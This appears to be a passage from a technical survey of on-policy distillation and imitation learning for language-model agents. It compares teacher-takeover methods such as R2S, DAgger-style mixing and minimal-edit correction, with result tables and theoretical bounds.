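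Comparing whole answers gives a much tighter bound. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) uses the fact that the divergences on the student's own states add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete answers. The total here is 0.1, so applying the same inequality once gives a gap of at most √(0.1/2), or about 0.22.

On-policy distillation has been efficient in practice. Thinking Machines Lab started with a student model that scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on 400,000 prompts with answers written by another model. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70 per cent with about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from the earlier trend, the lab estimates that reaching 70 per cent with more prewritten answers would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

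### When following the teacher lowers the reward

A better teacher can still give harmful advice if the student can't carry it out. In the cliff road example, the learner earns 0.8 on the long road and would fall off the narrow one, where the expert earns 1. If the learner follows the expert with a small probability α at each of the two decisions, it earns

0.8 − 0.8α + α².

At α = 0.1 this is 0.73, so moving slightly towards a better expert makes the learner worse. The initial rate of change, −0.8, is the all-learner estimate.

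Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) base a training method on this kind of estimate in *When to Follow the Teacher*. They weight each teacher action by its advantage for the student, which is how much the action changes the chance of success if the student writes everything else. Because the student both reaches the state and finishes the answer, this advantage can be estimated from the student's ordinary answers, without takeovers.

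For each token, the method multiplies the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, capped at 4, by the answer's reward minus the average reward of the student's other answers to the same question. A second term subtracts the student's own average, leaving only the advantage. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with the method scored 2.4 percentage points above the baselines on AIME 2024 and 3.3 points above on another competition set. On a set of coding tasks in several languages, ordinary on-policy distillation did best.

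### What happens when the teacher takes over?

Researchers often attribute the failures of on-policy distillation for agents to compounding error. In this account, the student's mistakes lead to states where the teacher is unreliable, so the teacher's scores there are of little use. Zhao and Yu (2026) tested this explanation in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* by letting the teacher act from such states.

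The experiments used three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). Episodes had at most 30 turns, or 15 in WebShop. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 9 billion. The teacher took over each of the untrained student's episodes at the turn where the student's written reasoning differed most from what the teacher would write. It did this eight times per episode, playing to the end each time. The main comparison used only states from the fifth turn on, about 700 to 800 per environment.

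| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success if the student continues | 39.9% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| Success if the teacher takes over | 44.2% | 10.2% | 27.5% |
| Share of the student's failures that a takeover rescued | 45.2% | 14.4% | 51.7% |

The teacher did better than the student in all three environments. Over all the states Zhao and Yu collected, it did better in 11 of 12 combinations of teacher, student and environment. They conclude that the student hasn't drifted into states the teacher can't handle.

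That claim is too strong for WebShop, where nine in ten takeovers failed. When the teacher acted from the beginning, it succeeded in 33.5 per cent of WebShop tasks and 63.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, far more often than in its takeovers. The comparison is rough because the takeovers had fewer turns left and came from different and probably harder tasks. Even so, the student's earlier turns may have caused some of the failures.

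A takeover at a given turn also doesn't measure how much expected success would drop if the student wrote only that turn. The teacher's expected success from a state minus the student's is the sum of all remaining one-step differences, by the learner-first identity applied to the rest of the episode. With 26 turns left in ALFWorld, an advantage of 4.3 points averages about 0.17 points per turn, and any one turn may account for most of the advantage or none of it. Measuring a single difference would require having the student write one turn before the teacher takes over, then comparing the result with an immediate takeover.

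### Why the teacher's scores allow delay

Zhao and Yu found that the main problem was in the scores. A student that keeps searching or checking can run out of turns. Each extra search looks reasonable by itself, so the teacher scores it well even though it uses up a turn. In the learner-first identity, the loss from a wasted turn is the resulting drop in the teacher's chance of finishing, but the token score has no term for this drop.

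To test this, the teacher scored the student's words twice, once normally and once with a successful takeover from the same state added to its context. Adding the takeover lowered the probability of hedging words such as "maybe" by 8 to 13 per cent and of searching words such as "check" by 6 to 17 per cent. The probability of other words in the student's reasoning fell by only 4 to 5 per cent.

Their repair, called R2S, teaches the teacher to give the second kind of score without seeing the takeover:

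1. Collect up to 2,400 states and let the teacher take over eight times from each.
2. Keep the states where enough takeovers pass a check, such as agreement among the outcomes or approval by a language model. Choose the shortest passing takeover for each.
3. Show this takeover to the original teacher and record its probabilities for the student's own words from that turn to the end of the episode.
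4. Train a copy of the teacher to produce the same probabilities without the takeover.
5. Use the copy as the teacher in ordinary on-policy distillation.

| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher acting alone | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |
| Student before training | 43.4% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| Student trained with the original teacher | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
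| Student trained with a teacher that only imitated the chosen takeovers | 76.8% | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| Student trained with R2S | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

The R2S student also ran out of turns about half as often as the ordinary one. Across all 12 combinations, R2S beat the best of three competing methods by 12.8 points on average. Even when the 4-billion-parameter model was its own teacher, R2S raised its success rate in ALFWorld from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for ordinary distillation.

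After ordinary distillation, the student in the table did at least as well as its teacher everywhere, but it also ran out of turns almost as often. It had learned the teacher's delays by imitating it successfully, so a bound on the performance gap J(E) − J(L) could not have revealed the problem. R2S instead replaces the expert with a better one. The fourth row shows that at least about half of the improvement comes from the chosen takeovers alone.

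R2S doesn't use the task reward, but its checks can rely on something close to it. In ScienceWorld, the main version considered only takeovers that ended with the environment's completion message. Using a language model to judge the takeovers without this message produced an equally good student, which scored 50.3 per cent. The method needs 19,200 takeover episodes per combination and an environment that can return to any earlier state. Each result in the table comes from a single training run.

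### Mixing student and teacher turns

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, attribute more of the trouble to compounding error. They trained students of 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix reported faults in real software, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher. They compared DAgger-style episodes, in which a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts at each turn, with AggreVaTe-style ones, in which the student starts and the teacher finishes. In both, the teacher's share of turns falls during training, and the student learns to predict what the teacher would write at each turn. The table gives the share of faults each student fixed on 466 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

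| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behaviour cloning of successful teacher episodes | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Coin flip at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With 466 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

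Li and colleagues also measured the reverse KL divergence per token on the 4B student's own episodes. With behaviour cloning, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while with both mixtures it stayed near 0.10. They interpret the rise as a sign that the teacher's episodes don't cover the student's states. On-policy distillation started slowly because the untrained student often got stuck early. After about 3,000 training samples, it solved 13 of 100 test tasks, compared with 20 for each mixture.

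Unlike the original AggreVaTe, Li and colleagues' version ignores whether the episode succeeded, so every disagreement counts equally.

An agent's turn contains reasoning and notes as well as an action, and all of this text becomes part of the next state. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) argue that correcting only a student agent's click leaves its faulty plan in place, while having the teacher take over fills the rest of the episode with the teacher's states and style. In their method, the teacher finds the first mistake in a failed web task and rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and action at each step from there on, in the student's style. Students trained on these rewrites scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than the comparison methods, which included behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning.

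### Correcting a whole answer at once

If a student model goes wrong early in its answer to a hard problem, scoring its later tokens does little to show it how to solve the problem. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) therefore have a stronger model correct the failed answer with as few changes as possible. The student trains on the difference between the two answers, then writes new answers for the next round of corrections.

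Their bound compares the best student over all rounds with the highest possible reward J*. With rewards between 0 and 1 per token and the notation of the DAgger bound, it is

**J* − J(L) ≤ μH(ε_N + γ_N) + ηmH.**

The first part is DAgger's bound, with the best possible policy as the expert. The disagreement rate is now measured on the corrected texts, because the student trains on those states. The second part accounts for this change of states. The edit size m counts inserted and deleted tokens, so replacing one token counts as 2. The constant η is the most that one insertion or deletion in the earlier text can change the average cost of the student's next decision. At each of H tokens, this cost can therefore differ by at most ηm between the student's text and the corrected one.

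The second part grows linearly with H if m stays the same as answers get longer. It grows quadratically if the correction replaces the whole answer, because m then grows with H. With H = 1,000 and η = 0.0001, an edit size of 10 adds 1 to the bound and an edit size of 1,000 adds 100.

The assumption that η is small is strong. On the returnable road, a learner that never returns has an error rate of 0.01 on the road and 1 off it. One wrong action changes the error rate from 0.01 to 1, so η is about 0.5. Replacing that action alone adds almost H, the whole range of the reward, to the bound.

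Deshmukh and colleagues tested how edit size affects training, using 122 school mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter student had failed 16 times each. After training with minimal corrections, the student solved 56 per cent of them and 91.6 per cent of other problems. With two kinds of larger rewrite, it solved only about 30 and 25 per cent of the hard problems, and its score on the others fell as low as 80.7 per cent. With complete reference solutions, which ignored its attempts, it solved 48.9 per cent of the hard problems, more than with either larger rewrite, but only 74.4 per cent of the others. The experiment didn't vary the horizon, so it doesn't test whether the loss grows linearly or quadratically.

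### Different objectives, even without errors

In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the two methods have different training goals. They study a student that learns from several teachers and can represent any distribution over answers. Training on the teachers' texts minimises the forward KL divergence, and the best student is a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. Training on the student's own texts minimises the reverse KL divergence, and the best student is a weighted geometric mean, which is the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of that teacher's weight, rescaled to sum to one. The same description applies to a single teacher if training penalises moving away from the initial student, which then acts as a second teacher.

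In one example with ten possible answers, an expert teacher with weight 0.9 gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and a second teacher guesses at random. The right answer has a probability of 0.90 under the forward target and 0.98 under the reverse target. This difference may explain why on-policy training often preserves existing skills better.

The reverse target is worse if the second teacher almost rules out the right answer. When that teacher's probability for it is 10⁻¹⁸, the reverse target falls to about 0.50, while the forward target stays at 0.89. Such small probabilities are normal for whole texts, because sixty tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

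Sequence length can also change the target. In another example, the first token is either right or wrong, and the expert picks the right one with probability 0.99. The expert then continues almost predictably after a right start and at random after a wrong one. The second teacher, with weight 0.1, always chooses at random. The forward target picks the right first token with probability 0.94 at any length. For the reverse target, that probability is 0.98 when the sequence is one token long, 0.85 at 40 tokens and 0.11 at 100, because raising probabilities to a power below 1 favours starts with many different continuations.

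This is the exact optimum for complete texts, so no error accumulates. A student trained with a discount factor of zero wouldn't have this problem, because it would match each token separately and choose the right start with probability 0.98 at any text length.

### Is compounding error the main trouble?

Li and colleagues treat compounding error as the central problem, while Zhao and Yu call that explanation incomplete. Their results conflict most directly on whether it helps to let the teacher take some of the turns. Li and colleagues' software agents did better with this approach than with ordinary on-policy distillation. Zhao and Yu tested a similar method, Guided-OPD, and in ALFWorld it lowered their 4-billion-parameter student's success rate from 65.8 to 61.6 per cent.

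The student's initial ability may explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues' students solved only about a tenth of the tasks before training, while Zhao and Yu's 4-billion-parameter student already solved 43 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. With a 2-billion-parameter student that started at 15 per cent, Guided-OPD raised success from 58.0 to 63.6 per cent. Guided-OPD also helped the smaller student slightly in ScienceWorld, where it started at 3 per cent, but made no difference in WebShop. Early mistakes probably matter more when a student rarely gets far enough to learn anything else, though single training runs can't establish this.

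Liu and colleagues' theory suggests that using the student's own states may not be enough to solve the problem. They construct a two-step task with a good and a bad candidate policy. The bad policy often visits a state where the good one would do badly but which the good one almost never reaches. Training on the bad policy's episodes therefore makes the good policy look worse, and standard methods can keep the bad one indefinitely. The remedy is to give a state less weight if the candidate would visit it less often than the policy that collected the data.

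They also prove that recorded teacher episodes can be as informative as the student's own, up to constants, even when no candidate matches the teacher. The recordings must include the teacher's probability for each action. The result also assumes a bound on how many times more likely any candidate can make an episode than the teacher does, and this bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. Under these conditions, a student can learn to avoid its own mistakes without acting during training. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which behaviour cloning matched the expert when the student could represent it.
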